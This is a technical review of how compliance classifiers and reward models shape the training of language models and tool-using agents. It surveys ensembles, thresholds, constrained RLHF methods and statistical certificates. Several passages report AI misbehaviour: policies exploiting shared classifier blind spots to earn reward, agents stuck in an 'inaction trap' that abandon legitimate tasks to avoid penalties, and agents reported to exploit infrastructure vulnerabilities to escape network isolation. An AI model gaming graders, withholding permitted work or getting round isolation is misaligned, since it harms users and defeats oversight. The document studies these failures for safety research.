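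With $\sigma = 1$, no offset and 32 answers, the bound on the gap is 2.63 for one judge. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 lower it to 2.04, and an unlimited number would lower it only to 1.86. The bound keeps growing slowly as the number of answers increases. With five judges and about 320 answers, it is the same as with one judge and 32 answers.

The assumption about large errors is easy to break. Suppose all judges share a rare blind spot that makes them overrate one answer in a million by 1, and they make no other errors. The variance of their average error is then about one in a million. A developer who uses that figure for $v$, with a million answers, gets a maximum expected gap of about 0.005. But a million samples have a 63 per cent chance of including the overrated answer, and if it is selected, the gap is 1. The theorem is still correct, because this error is not sub-Gaussian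 with so small a $v$, but the developer could not detect the problem from the measured variance.

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the policy changes in response to earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that adapt in this way, but only if the errors stay centred and sub-Gaussian given everything that has happened so far. A policy that has found a blind spot breaks this condition because it keeps producing answers whose scores are wrong in the same direction. They state that the result does not cover training where the condition fails.

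### Why agreement proves little

A developer might hope to find shared errors by studying the judges' scores more closely. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Take any function $h(a)$ that averages zero over the answers, add it to the true quality of each answer and subtract it from every judge's error:

$$\big(q(a) + h(a)\big) + b_j + \big(e_j(a) - h(a)\big) = r_j(a).$$

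If five classifiers all miss the same violation, they give the response the same low violation scores they would give a harmless one. No calculation based on those scores can distinguish the two cases, and more data of the same kind would not help.

Disagreement measures something else. If each error is the sum of a shared part $s$ and a separate part $u_j$ for each judge, all independent of one another, then

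$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(s) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u_j).$$

Errors that the judges share do not affect how much they disagree, so their average can be badly wrong when they agree closely, or accurate when they disagree a great deal. The uncertainty penalty described earlier depends only on disagreement, so it does not penalize shared errors.

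Finding shared errors therefore requires an outside measure of quality, such as human labels or an exact check. If that measure is noisy, its errors make the judges appear to share a mistake, because every judge differs from it in the same direction. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can remove this distortion if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. For compliance, these might be labels from two groups of human reviewers, though groups with the same instructions could still overlook the same harm.

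### What the tests on real models showed

In one experiment, Afrin and Shihab combined four reward models from three model families and measured quality with a fifth reward model from a different family. Together, the four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because noise in the fifth model would be counted as error shared by the other four.

An ensemble can considerably reduce how much scores overstate quality without making the selected answers much better. When the search chose among 32 answers from a small language model, the four-model panel overstated the selected answer's quality by 0.80, compared with 1.19 for a single model. When another small model wrote the answers, the overstatement fell from 1.27 to 0.69. The selected answer's shortfall from the best available answer fell only from 1.80 to 1.62 in one case and from 1.72 to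 1.45 in the other.

In a separate test, Afrin and Shihab tried all 31 possible combinations of five reward models on 120 school maths problems, again with 32 candidate answers per problem. A program can check the answers to these problems. Using all five models raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate rules, including the worst case, an uncertainty penalty and weights based on the measured correlations, picked correct answers reliably more often than the plain average.

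All the rules performed poorly in absolute terms. About 37 per cent of the problems had at least one correct answer among the candidates, but the plain average picked a correct one for only 10 per cent. The model that wrote the answers solved only about 3 per cent of problems on a single attempt, so this test may be weak evidence about stronger models.

Afrin and Shihab also derived a statistical certificate for scores within a known range, which avoids the sub-Gaussian assumption. It held in this test but was too loose to be useful. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was 0.017. They calculate that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs.

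### Cheaper versions

Running several large classifiers on every training output takes a lot of compute, and the ensembles that work best also need each classifier to be pretrained separately. Researchers have therefore tried to get some of the benefit from a single network. One approach gives the network several output layers. Another, called WARM, averages the parameters of several trained reward models into one model.

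In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create the variety inside a single model. They copy some of its layers into eight parallel "experts". One expert is always active, and a router chooses among the other seven for each piece of text. After training the model on human preferences, they average the experts' parameters to get back an ordinary network of the original size. The table gives the resources required for a reward model with 1.1 billion parameters.

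| Method | Training time | Scoring time, relative to one model |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | About 1 hour | 1.00 |
| Ensemble of four | About 4 hours | 4.04 |
| Experts, not merged | About 1.5 hours | 2.39 |
| Experts, merged | About 2 hours | 1.00 |

The merged model reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. During reinforcement learning, the score from a larger reward model still fell after its peak, though stayed well above the level reached with a single ordinary reward model. The comparison with true ensembles was mixed. When the router had used six experts at a time, the resulting policy beat one trained on the mean of four reward models in 22.0 per cent of comparisons and lost in 17.6 per cent. With four experts at a time, it won 11.8 per cent and lost 17.1 per cent. The remaining comparisons in both cases were ties.

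Merging has two drawbacks for a compliance classifier. All the experts start as copies of the same layers, so they probably share errors, as models with different fine-tuning seeds do. The merged network also returns only one score, so a developer can no longer apply a worst-case rule or see whether the experts disagreed. On human judgements of harmlessness, Fu and Xue's best merged version of this model chose the preferred response 58.4 per cent of the time, which is too close to chance for a reward that overrides everything else.

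Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, keep the full ensemble but use its disagreement differently. They multiply the KL penalty for each response by the variance $\sigma^2(x,y)$ of the reward models' scores, so the policy stays closer to its starting point where the scores are uncertain. The best policy is then proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat R(x,y)}{\beta\, \sigma^2(x,y)}\right),$$

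where $\hat R$ is the average score.

In the experiment, GPT-2, a small and old language model, was trained 80 times with the new penalty and 80 times with the ordinary one, using ten reward models. A larger reward model scored the results. The estimated risk of ending up no better than the starting policy was 5 per cent with the new penalty and 29 per cent without it. Average reward was about the same, so the method made training more reliable but did not improve the average result. It also doesn't reduce the amount of scoring, since all ten models still have to score every output.

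A version that needs less compute prompts a single language model for a range of plausible scores for each response and treats a wide range as high uncertainty. It also lowered the risk, in one case from 36 to 7 per cent. But Banerjee and colleagues defined the true reward in that test as the midpoint of the range, which assumes that the range is in the right place.

The theory behind the method assumes that errors are normally distributed and independent from one response to the next. A blind spot breaks this assumption because it affects a whole family of similar responses. The formula can then make matters worse by giving a much larger boost to a violation that every model confidently passes than to one that divides them. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response with an average score of 1 and a variance of 1 has its starting probability multiplied by about 22,000 before rescaling. If the models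 agree more closely and the variance is 0.5, the multiplier is about 485 million.

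## Can a stricter threshold or a statistical guarantee make up for the errors?

An ensemble cannot remove an error that all its members share, and each extra member adds to the compute needed for scoring. A developer can instead keep one classifier and change how training uses its scores. The options include flagging outputs at a lower score, limiting the score of every response instead of the average score, and releasing a model only after it passes a statistical test. These methods help most with outputs that score near the boundary between pass and fail, and much less with violations that score very low.

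### Moving the threshold

If a classifier returns a score, the developer has to choose a threshold, and any output that scores at or above it counts as a violation. In this invented example, a classifier scores 15 outputs between 0 and 1, where higher is worse. The five violations score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.03. The ten compliant outputs score 0.93, 0.70, 0.55, 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01.

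| Threshold | Violations that pass | Compliant outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.03 | None |
| 0.50 | 0.40, 0.03 | 0.93, 0.70, 0.55 |
| 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.93, 0.70, 0.55, 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.93, 0.70, 0.55, 0.45, 0.30 |
| 0.03 | None | All except 0.02 and 0.01 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.35 catches one more violation and wrongly flags one more compliant output, which may be a fair exchange. Lowering it to 0.20 flags another compliant output and catches no more violations. To catch the violation scored 0.03, the developer has to flag eight of the ten compliant outputs. Raising the threshold enough to avoid flagging the compliant output scored 0.93 means missing four of the five violations.

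Each threshold gives one pair of error rates, and these pairs form the classifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold only selects a different point on this curve, and a better classifier is needed to change the curve itself.

The best point depends on how bad each error is. *Don't Walk the Line* gives a simple model of this choice for a filter that blocks outputs before the user sees them. Let $t$ be the probability that an output is a violation, $u$ the value of the answer to the user, and $k$ the cost of blocking a compliant answer, with the harm of a violation set to 1. Showing the output is worth $u - t$ and blocking it is worth $-(1-t)k$, so blocking is better when

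$$t > \frac{u+k}{1+k}.$$

With $u = 0$ and a violation 20 times as bad as a wrongly blocked answer ($k = 0.05$), the threshold is about 0.048. This calculation is valid only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so that, for example, 3 per cent of outputs scoring 0.03 are violations. Scores that are accurate for the starting model's outputs may be inaccurate after training, because training favours violations that score low and earn a high task reward.

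As the earlier gate example shows, a stricter threshold can achieve little in such a case. Halving the missed violations still left them at about 46 per cent of the output after training. If the stricter threshold also tripled the false positives from 45 to 135, violations would make up about 49 per cent of the output, because fewer compliant responses would remain.

### Limits on the average and on each response

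Safe RLHF limits the average cost, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a policy's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, so the policy satisfies an average limit of zero.

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts only the part of each cost that lies above zero:

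$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; R(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c(x,y),\,0)\big].$$

If a policy ever produces a response with a positive cost, a large enough $\lambda$ makes its objective arbitrarily low, so the best policy keeps the cost of every response at or below zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a similar fixed penalty but applies it to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, whereas RePO averages the excess of each response. If two equally likely responses have costs of −10 and 5 and the limit is zero, the average cost is −2.5, so its excess is 0, while the average excess in RePO is 2.5.

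No ordinary language model can satisfy the condition exactly, since its violation rate never reaches zero. In training, $\lambda$ grows with the average excess and never falls, so Peng and colleagues cap it. Once it reaches the cap, the method is in effect a large fixed penalty on each unsafe response. Responses that the cost model scores as safe receive only the task reward, and those it scores as unsafe receive a mixture of reward and cost.

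Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B this way and compared the results with Safe RLHF and SACPO.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
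| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Safe RLHF's Llama policy had an average cost almost 7 below zero, even though nearly a quarter of its responses had a positive cost, because the negative costs of other responses offset them. RePO reduced that share to under a tenth. The reward model's helpfulness score also rose slightly for both models under RePO, whereas it fell under Safe RLHF.

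The cost model's figures overstate RePO's safety, because RePO was trained on the same cost model's signal. GPT-4 rated far fewer responses safe, with a gap of 24 points for Alpaca-7B, but it judged mostly different prompts, so the gap does not directly measure the cost model's errors. GPT-4 also reversed the order of Safe RLHF and SACPO on Alpaca-7B. It still ranked RePO first for both models, so RePO's improvement is probably real.

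RePO's per-response limit stops very safe answers from offsetting harmful ones, but it doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes. A missed violation still has a cost at or below zero, so the model trains on its task reward with no penalty. A false positive may do more damage than under an average limit, because very safe answers can no longer offset a harmless answer wrongly given a cost of 0.8.

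The size of the worst harms matters too, and an average says little about them. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of the policy's responses stay at or below, and $Q_{\pi_0}(q)$ the same for the starting model. Their method, RAD, requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\pi_0}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

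where $\kappa$ is the required improvement and the weights $w(q)$ decide which part of the distribution counts. Equal weights cover all responses alike. Weights only on the highest costs target the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst responses.

The formula doesn't count any part of the distribution that gets worse. With equal weights and $\kappa = 10$, the value used in the experiments, a policy passes if the safer half of its responses improves by 30 while the more harmful half worsens by 5. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted cost will fall only for cases where no part gets worse, and report that the worsening typically shrinks towards zero during training.

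They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings. The cost model itself classified 97 per cent of responses as safe with CVaR weights, against 93 per cent under Safe RLHF. The CVaR policy had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF's but a lower cost among its worst responses, as intended. GPT-4o-mini compared the policies' responses with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts absent from training. Equal weights showed no advantage (38.0 per cent wins, 39.8 per cent losses). One of the versions that stressed high costs won 30.4 per cent and lost 20.7 per cent. The CVaR version's lead, 28.6 to 24.9 per cent, was smaller than the variation between training runs.

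These weights apply to the learned cost. If the cost model scores a grave violation as harmless, the violation ranks among the safest responses, and CVaR gives it zero weight.

### Training under a pessimistic limit, then testing

None of these methods gives the developer a reason to trust that the finished policy meets its limit on new prompts. HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, adds a test for this:

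1. The developer splits the prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Training maximises task reward under a deliberately pessimistic limit. In place of the average cost, the average plus $K$ standard deviations must stay within the limit $d$. The multiplier $K$ is larger when the training batches or the held-out set are small. The margin is there because training checks the limit again and again on the same prompts, so a policy may appear to satisfy it by luck.
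3. The trained policy answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the developer calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the developer accepts the policy. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

For $m$ held-out answers with average cost $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, the bound is

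$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error, and $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 in large samples when $\delta = 0.1$. Suppose the average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 10 and the limit is 0. The policy passes with 4,000 held-out prompts, where the bound is about −0.3, but fails with only 100, where the bound is about 0.8.

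A policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit can pass only if the upper bound falls below that true average, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This guarantee assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a good approximation in large samples.

The experiments covered Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the whole procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with $\delta = 0.1$ and found no failures. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, 30 independent runs would all succeed only about 4 per cent of the time, so the result supports the claim. However, every candidate passed the held-out test, so these runs don't show that the test can reject a bad policy.

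With Llama-3.2-3B, they tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, using 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 for the test. HC-RLHF met all five limits and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, in a single run each. GPT-4 compared the two methods' Llama policies on 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29. For helpfulness, it rated HC-RLHF's response better on 55 prompts and worse on 30. The harmlessness result could just barely be due to chance, but it is the main evidence that does not come from the learned cost.

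### What the guarantee covers

The paper defines a safe policy as one whose average *learned* cost is within the limit. The guarantee therefore covers true harm only as far as the cost model's scores are right. If the cost model scores the policy's answers 2 points too low on average, the policy with a bound of −0.3 could have a true average of 1.7. More held-out prompts would narrow the interval but would not correct this error.

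The same calculation works for a pass-or-fail classifier. In the gate example, 63 per cent of the trained policy's outputs were violations, but the classifier flagged only 0.04 per cent of all outputs. If it flagged two of 4,000 held-out outputs, the 90 per cent upper bound on the flag rate would be about 0.1 per cent. The policy would therefore pass a very strict test even though most of its outputs broke the rule.

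False alarms make a good policy fail, or push training towards refusals. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. With a cost model like that, a pessimistic limit pushes the policy even harder to avoid topics where such words come up.

HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the terms that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. A certified average cost below zero therefore has no clear meaning, even if the model ranks responses well.

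The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the held-out set, and it limits only the average, so good answers can still offset bad ones. It applies to one run, so a developer who retrains after each failure and tests on fresh prompts could have up to a 65 per cent chance of accepting a bad policy within ten attempts, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$.

### Certifying the true violation rate

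A guarantee about real violations needs some human labels. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, combine a small set of labelled outputs with a much larger set that only a classifier has judged. The small set shows what share $a$ of violations the classifier flags and what share $b$ of compliant outputs it flags. If the true violation rate is $v$, the expected flag rate is

$$f = b + (a - b)\,v.$$

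Feng and colleagues set $v$ to the highest violation rate the developer will accept, and the policy passes only if its observed flag rate is below

$$f - z\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + v^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{n_1} + (1-v)^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{n_0}}.$$

The large set has $n$ outputs, the labelled set has $n_1$ violations and $n_0$ compliant outputs, and $z$ is 1.645 for a 5 per cent risk of passing a bad policy. The last two terms under the root allow for uncertainty about the classifier's error rates.

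The classifier from earlier has $a = 0.90$ and $b = 0.05$. If the maximum violation rate is 2 per cent, the expected flag rate at that limit is 6.7 per cent. With 10,000 outputs in the large set and 1,000 human labels, 20 of them violations, the margin is about 1.2 points, so the policy passes only if the classifier flags fewer than 5.5 per cent of its outputs. The classifier would flag 5 per cent even if the policy were perfectly compliant. To have an even chance of passing, the policy needs a true violation rate of about 0.6 per cent, well below the 2 per cent that the developer was willing to accept.

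In this case, certification works better with the 1,000 human labels alone than with the classifier added. A simple test on those labels would pass any policy with an observed violation rate below about 1.3 per cent. Under the condition Feng and colleagues derive, the classifier would help with a policy that breaks the rule 1 per cent of the time only if its false positive rate were roughly 0.4 per cent or lower. When violations are rare, uncertainty about the false positives outweighs the information the classifier adds.

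The experiments used Alpaca-7B responses from the SafeRLHF dataset, with Llama models as judges. When the judge was accurate, the combined test certified good models more often than a test using human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference, an existing way of combining the two kinds of label, usually did better still. Neither performed nearly as well as an ideal test that uses the judge's exact error rates.

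The labels have to come from the trained policy's own outputs. In the gate example, the classifier would catch 90 per cent of violations in labelled outputs from the starting model but miss nearly all of them in those from the trained policy. Any bias in the human labels also carries over to the certificate, and a single average error rate can hide a high error rate on one type of response. Feng and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for different types.

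### Steering away from doubtful outputs

The sixth-tenths and four-tenths scores in the invented table are a different problem from the violation at 0.03, since the policy could avoid them.

Boundary guidance, the method in *Don't Walk the Line*, trains the policy to avoid outputs that score near the threshold, where a filter makes most of its mistakes, both wrongly blocking outputs and wrongly allowing them. In the earlier model of blocking, with a constant value $u$ for the answer, the expected benefit falls as $t$ rises towards the threshold and rises again beyond it, because blocking is then more likely to be correct.

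The main reward adds $t$ to a helpfulness score when $t$ is at least 0.5 and subtracts $t$ otherwise. As printed, it adds 0.95 for an obvious violation with $t = 0.95$ and subtracts 0.05 for a clearly compliant answer with $t = 0.05$, apparently because a constant was dropped from only one half of the formula. A version without the helpfulness score gives both answers −0.05. Neither version puts compliance first, since both rely on the filter to block the policy's violations.

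The experiments used Llama Guard 2 as the filter for four models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 rated what users would see, scoring harm from 0 to 3. Average harm fell for every model, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.14 to 0.03 for Qwen2.5-14B. Helpfulness rose slightly for three models and fell by a statistically insignificant 0.05 points for the largest. The ratings do not show how much of the gain came from fewer filter errors and how much from a safer policy.

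Another variant tested the reliance on the filter by rewarding more blatant violations on harmful prompts, on the theory that the filter would catch them more easily. For Qwen2.5-14B, the number of blocked responses rose from 33 to 305, but average harm nearly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.27, because some of the extra violations got through.

Boundary guidance can therefore reduce both false positives and false negatives among borderline outputs. It does not correct confident errors and may encourage them, since a violation that scores 0.03 receives almost the highest reward possible for a low score. The paper acknowledges that the method depends on the filter being more accurate far from its threshold, an assumption that may not hold well enough in very high-stakes settings.

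### Calibrating the multiplier when the model answers

A developer can also leave the policy's weights unchanged and apply the limit when the model answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called LARA. In its simplest form, the model writes several candidate answers and the system returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. This requires choosing a value for $\lambda$.

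For a given $\lambda$, the ideal policy is the same as in training with a fixed penalty. Chittepu and colleagues show that its average cost changes with $\lambda$ at a rate of $-\operatorname{Var}(c)/\beta$, with the variance averaged over prompts. A variance is never negative, so a larger $\lambda$ never raises the average cost. LARA can therefore sample answers to a small set of prompts and find the right $\lambda$ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. It tries a larger $\lambda$ if the estimated average cost is above the limit and a smaller one if it is below. A theorem bounds the error in $\lambda$ from using a limited number of prompts and answers.

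For Llama-3.2-3B, the search selected $\lambda = 0.6$. Smaller values pushed the average cost over its limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. Choosing among candidates with this $\lambda$ gave the best balance of any method that left the weights unchanged, as scored by separate reward and cost models on 1,024 prompts, but Safe RLHF, which retrains the policy, did better.

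GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness differed little whether $\lambda$ was 0, 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, because its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. They recommend relying on the reward and cost models instead. They may be right, but the judge's ratings would also differ little if a larger $\lambda$ mostly selected answers that score well on cost models without being much safer. Human ratings could settle the question.

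LARA corrects a badly chosen multiplier but takes the cost model as given, so it does not reduce false positives or false negatives in the scores. An answer with a missed violation can still be selected if its task reward is high, and if the model overestimates the cost of every answer, the search chooses a larger $\lambda$ than necessary. LARA's limit also applies to the average cost, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones. LARA is faster to repair, however, because correcting the cost model requires only a new search for $\lambda$, while a policy trained on the old scores needs retraining.

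## What changes when the model acts over many steps?

The methods described so far grade one response at a time. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools, for example to search files, run commands or send payments, and reads each result before choosing its next action. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, often dozens of steps long.

A model's good behaviour in chat is weak evidence that it will behave well with tools. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B never broke a rule in its text-only answers. With tools, it attempted or carried out a violation in 63 per cent of baseline scenarios and 85 per cent of ambiguous ones.

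### Where the violation lies

A violation can be a single action, such as deleting a customer's database, or a series of actions that are each harmless. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks that limit how many requests an agent may send to an outside service. Each request is allowed on its own, but the total can exceed the limit, even if the agent spreads its requests over several accounts.

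The final state may not reveal the violation either. In another of Shen's tasks, an agent repairs software and must publish a test report for the current version. If it publishes an outdated report and replaces it later, everything looks correct at the end even though the agent broke the rule along the way.

The same action can also be permitted at one step and prohibited at the next. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in conversations that average 14.7 turns, during which an approval may expire or the recipient of some data may change. A classifier that reads only the latest action cannot detect these changes. A classifier that reads only the final answer can also miss how the agent reached it. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives an example of two runs with the same correct answer, where one agent looked up the evidence and the other answered from memory.

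### How false positives add up

Suppose a classifier checks every step and wrongly flags a share $f$ of compliant steps. If its errors are independent, the probability that a compliant run of $n$ steps receives at least one flag is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

| Steps in the run | 1% false positives per step | 0.1% false positives per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
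| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% |

The classifier needs a false positive rate of about 0.1 per cent per step to flag at most 5 per cent of compliant 50-step runs.

Real errors are probably correlated, so the share of runs with a false positive can differ greatly from these figures. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of steps, it could flag anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent of 50-step runs. Suppose an alarming word appears throughout 2 per cent of tasks, and the classifier wrongly flags half the steps in those tasks and none elsewhere. The rate per step is still 1 per cent, but only 2 per cent of runs receive a flag. However, the flags always fall on the same tasks, which the policy can learn to abandon. A developer therefore has to measure false positives on whole runs, because the rate per step doesn't determine the rate per run.

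Repeated violations are easier to catch when the classifier's misses are random. If it misses a random 10 per cent of violations, an agent that commits three in one run escapes detection only 0.1 per cent of the time. Repetition doesn't help if all three are of a kind that the classifier always misses.

False positives also favour short runs. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) uses a run-level gate, which gives the task reward only if the whole run stays within a cost limit. Suppose a similar gate gives the reward only if no step is flagged, and the false positive rate is 1 per cent per step. A careful 50-step method that succeeds 90 per cent of the time receives an average reward of $0.9 \times 0.605 = 0.54$. A hasty 10-step method that succeeds 65 per cent of the time receives $0.65 \times 0.904 = 0.59$, so training would favour it. The 40 steps it leaves out might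 include asking the customer for confirmation. With a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the careful method would average 0.86 and the hasty one 0.64.

A fixed penalty for each flag has a similar effect. If completing the task is worth 1, doing nothing becomes the better choice when the penalty exceeds 100 for a one-step task, or 2 for a 50-step task.

In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) add up a learned cost for each step, discounting later steps, and limit the average total. Without discounting, a cost model that scores each step 0.02 too high would overstate the cost of a 50-step run by 1.

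### Which action was wrong?

Judging the whole run at once avoids some of the accumulation of classifier errors, but it doesn't show which action broke the rule. In its basic form, GRPO gives every action in a run the same score, so penalizing one forbidden command in a 50-action run also discourages the 49 good actions. Over many runs this partly evens out, because the good actions also appear in runs that passed. But learning takes longer, and if a forbidden action nearly always accompanies a legitimate one, training may suppress both.

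In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) attach the penalty to the offending action instead. A program checks each action against fixed rules. Li and Shi normalise the program's penalties and credits separately from the task reward, then combine the two. On a file-handling task, merging the same rule-based rewards into one score for the run doubled the number of runs needed to reach a set success rate.

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, used a different method to test the value of marking the wrong step. Yu trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of its own runs, in which the preferred run completed the task without breaking a rule and the rejected run broke one. When Yu cut the rejected run off just after the forbidden call, 9.2 per cent of the trained model's runs on new tasks contained a violation, compared with 16.9 per cent when the cut was at a random point. Each figure comes from one training run,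 and the confidence interval for the difference included zero on the tasks where every version could be scored.

An agent can break some rules without taking any single wrong step. If it exceeds its allowance on the twentieth request, the cause may be ten wasteful requests near the start. Elkoussy and Perez also point out that nobody can tell whether an agent has broken a rule such as "every opened file must eventually be closed" until the run ends.

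### Exact checks and transcript graders

For many rules about actions, a program can check compliance exactly. Yu used three or four such rules each for banking, travel and office work. One rule forbids sending money to anyone who is neither named by the user nor listed in the account's records. The program tracks where each piece of text came from, so an instruction planted in an email (a *prompt injection*) does not count as a request from the user.

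The program applies its rules without random error, but the rules do not always match what their author intended. On the training tasks, 71 of 570 successful runs contained a call that the program would refuse. In 26 of these, the refused call made the change the user had requested. The program also allows an injected payment if the recipient already appears in the account history. Both errors happen every time the same situation arises, so a policy could learn them. Yu recommends applying the program to the starting model's runs before training, to find legitimate requests that the program refuses.

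A language model that reads the transcript can judge things that are hard to check with code, such as whether a summary misleads the user. Its verdicts may be nearly unrelated to those of an exact check. Elkoussy and Perez asked agents where to find functions and classes in 16 software projects. Their program passed an answer only if every name, file path and number in it had appeared in a tool's output. A language-model judge read the same runs and decided whether the evidence supported every claim.

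The program passed 20.9 per cent of the answers and the judge passed 6.4 per cent. They agreed on 77.6 per cent, but nearly all of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.09. These figures imply that only about 2.4 per cent of answers passed both tests, so roughly six in ten of the answers that the judge accepted had failed the program's check. This does not fit Elkoussy and Perez's suggestion that the judge treats passing the program's check as necessary but not sufficient. Agreement figures alone cannot show whether the program or the judge was wrong about those answers.

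The program's one obvious weakness was that it automatically passed refusals and any answer without names, paths or numbers. When a stricter prompt required the agents to answer only from evidence, more answers passed, but most of the additional passes were refusals.

Li and Shi advise against using a learned judge of compliance in the reward, because the policy can learn to exploit the judge. But exact checks cover only violations someone anticipated. Shen cites an incident involving Hugging Face that OpenAI reported in August 2026. OpenAI's agents had exploited infrastructure vulnerabilities to get around network isolation and reach third-party systems. Shen presents this as an unforeseen route across a clear boundary and does not attribute it to a compliance grader. Asif and colleagues use both exact checks and learned judges in their evaluation. Programs check permissions and executed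 actions, language models judge what requires interpretation, and people review cases where the models' judgments are uncertain.

### Doing nothing as a form of refusal

A chat model refuses in words, but an agent can stop acting or avoid the tools that get flagged. An agent that takes no action commits no forbidden action, so a penalty alone favors inactivity. In Li and Shi's experiments, training with a penalty and no task reward reduced task success to zero in every run. They call this the "inaction trap".

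A model can learn to do as little as possible even when training includes a task reward. GRPO updates the model based on differences in reward between attempts at the same task. Early in training, every attempt at a hard task may fail. The task reward is then the same for all of them and only the penalties differ, so the attempt that did least may score best. Li and Shi counter this by also rewarding compliant actions, such as completing a required check, and by starting training with a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour.

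In Yu's experiment on simulated airline customer service, the agent made no changes to any booking in 60 conversations after preference training, so its violation rate was zero out of zero. It still passed 31.7 per cent of the tests, more than the original model's 21.7 per cent. The tests compare the final database with the correct one, so the passes must have come from tasks where nothing needed to change. A developer who looked only at violations and task success would have seen both improve.

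Stopping can also do harm, since an agent that stops halfway through a transaction may leave a payment made and a booking missing. Elkoussy and Perez compared no enforcement, warnings that allowed a retry, and ending the run after three violations of the same rule. Warnings improved compliance for five of seven models, while for three models, ending the run gave the lowest compliance of the three approaches. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) builds timing into the reward by using a judge that compares whole runs and can rank an early refusal above a late abort. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards the agent for asking the user before a sensitive call, which lets a legitimate task continue.

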